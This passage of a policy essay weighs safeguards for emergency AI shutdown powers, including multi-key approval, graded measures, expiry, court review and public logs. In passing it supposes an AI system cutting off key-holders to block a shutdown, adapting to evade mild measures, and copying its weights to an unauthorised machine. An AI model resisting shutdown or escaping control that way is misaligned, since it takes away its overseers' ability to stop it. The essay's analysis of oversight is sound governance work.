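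Those figures depend heavily on the holders making mistakes independently. Suppose each holder still consents wrongly 2% of the time, but half of those errors come from forged or faulty evidence that convinces all five. A wrongful shutdown then has a 1% chance of getting three keys, about 130 times the figure in the table, and the same chance of getting all five. Requiring more keys therefore adds almost no protection against the shared error, but still makes a justified shutdown less likely.

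Coercion does even more damage. If a president can dismiss two of the holders and they obey, a wrongful shutdown needs only one of the other three, and its chance rises to 5.9%. If the president controls three, the safeguard gives no protection against a wrongful shutdown. An opponent can also block a justified shutdown. If an AI system or a criminal cuts off two holders from their phones, the shutdown needs all three of the others, and its chance falls from 99.1% to 73%. If the rule required all five holders, cutting off one would prevent it.

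Choosing independent holders therefore matters more than having many of them, because five officials who all read the same briefing would add much less protection than five who reached their judgments independently. Holders should owe their jobs to different institutions, use separate means of communication and look at different evidence. In July 2026, for example, one holder might have examined OpenAI's records while another examined Hugging Face's.

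### Which safeguards help

On 16 November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom's administration published recommendations for a shutdown power with several safeguards. State officials could stop a model if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendations have no legal force unless the state legislature adopts them.

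**Narrow triggers** make it harder to use the switch for an unrelated purpose. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's power would apply only when a company refused to contain its own system. This limit is sensible because a cooperative operator will usually know more about its system than the state does. But the term "serious risk" leaves a lot to an official's judgment. Newsom is widely expected to run for president, and the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in the week the recommendations came out. Neither fact shows bad faith, but the person holding the power will often have some political interest in the companies it covers. A trigger should therefore depend on facts that an outsider can check, such as a system copying its weights to an unauthorised machine. It still has to allow action before anybody is hurt,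 or it will cause the inaction that the switch was meant to prevent.

**Graded measures** are probably the most useful safeguard, because they limit the damage from a false alarm, an intruder or an abusive official without making it much harder to act. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) suggest that officials ask where an incident comes from, what would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them. Blocking one account might stop a criminal misusing a commercial model, while an escaped agent might require several broader steps at once. California's proposal would require the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. But a capable AI could adapt while officials tried each mild step in turn, so they should be free to skip steps if they can explain why.

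Only the more harmful steps should require approval from several key-holders. One duty officer could order a one-hour pause, but three of five key-holders would have to agree to extend it. The officer could then act in an emergency without waiting for a meeting, and a mistaken order would interrupt service for only an hour. The officer should not be able to order one pause after another, since that would get around the one-hour limit.

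**Expiry** forces the holder to keep justifying the shutdown. It would be particularly valuable against open-ended restrictions like those some governments place on the internet. California's proposal would require officials to lift an order once the immediate danger had passed, but automatic expiry would be safer because officials might be slow to admit that the danger was over. A dangerous model could come back online if somebody missed a renewal deadline, but a reminder and a simple renewal procedure should prevent that.

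Finke considers a fixed time limit in a treaty easy to verify and well supported by precedent. He also quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a country generally can't withdraw from a treaty that says nothing about ending or leaving it, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Governments that want a temporary halt should therefore write the time limit into the treaty.

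**Court review** works best soon after an order, not before it. A California order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. An independent judge seems a much better check than the petition in Lieu's bill, which goes to the official who gave the order. Courts have been willing to rule against governments, as when a West African regional court declared a Senegalese internet shutdown unlawful in 2025. But a ruling months later does little for the people who lost access, and judges may defer to secret evidence about national security. A hearing within a few days, with a security-cleared lawyer who can challenge that evidence, would help more.

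**Public logs** would record who gave each order, on what grounds, how far it reached and when it ended. Logs alone don't prevent abuse. Indian law requires the authorities to publish their internet shutdown orders, yet India still had the second-highest number of shutdowns in 2025. But logs let journalists and courts notice a pattern. Companies could send a court a copy of every order as soon as it arrived, so that officials could not later deny or rewrite it. Details that would help an attacker could stay secret until engineers had fixed the weakness.

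**Drills** mainly reduce the risk of failing to act. California would require developers of large AI systems to show that they could shut down models in an emergency. Drills could also guard against intruders if testers sometimes sent a forged order to check whether staff noticed, since staff who have only practised obeying quickly may obey the wrong person.

**Compensation** would shift the cost of a mistaken order away from customers, who often have no protection now. The British industry group NEPIC quotes contract terms under which a supplier accepts no liability for losses from a "Service Suspension". It adds that hosting a model in Britain would not stop a technology company from shutting it down remotely. If the government paid customers $50 million for each day lost to a false alarm, and there were 3.65 one-day false alarms in ten years, the bill would average about $18 million a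 year, which is affordable. The money should come from a general public fund, because an agency paying from its own budget might hesitate in a real emergency. Compensation would do little to restrain a politician who wanted to punish a company, since taxpayers would pay.

### When the switch is global or irreversible

These safeguards are easiest to apply to a reversible order against one company. Some of them stop working when a shutdown covers the whole world or destroys equipment.

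| Safeguard | Global but reversible, such as refusing chip licences | Irreversible, such as a nuclear pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | Works if governments accept the same evidence | Works, but one mistake is final |
| Graded measures | Governments can start with training runs or one region | Help only before the final step |
| Several keys | Work if the holders are independent | Work, with no later chance to correct a shared error |
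| Expiry | Works | Useless, because the damage outlasts the order |
| Court review | Weak, because no court can bind every government | Useful only before the order |
| Public log | Works | Can assign blame but cannot prevent the harm |
| Drills | Can test communications and individual sites | Can rehearse the decision but not the effect |
| Compensation | Possible in principle, but the sums could be enormous | Cannot replace lives |

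A global shutdown could also do permanent harm. Even if governments renewed every chip licence the next day, patients could already have died because their hospitals lost AI. In a limited shutdown, unaffected countries could help the others, but a worldwide one would leave no country able to help. If states held keys to one another's AI infrastructure, they could prevent one government from restarting dangerous work alone, but each could also blackmail the rest.

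When a measure is irreversible, nearly all the protection has to come before anyone acts, from the trigger, the milder steps and the key-holders. An automatic doomsday device would remove the people who might doubt the alarm, but keeping people in charge still leaves a serious risk. Suppose officials connected the alarm from the first example to a weapon that needed three of five keys. Suppose also that each false alarm had a 1% chance of convincing enough key-holders, because they all shared the same bad evidence. Over 30 years, the alarm would produce about 11 false alarms, with about a 10% chance that one of them would set off the weapon. The same alarm and key-holders could sensibly control a one-hour pause of a chatbot.
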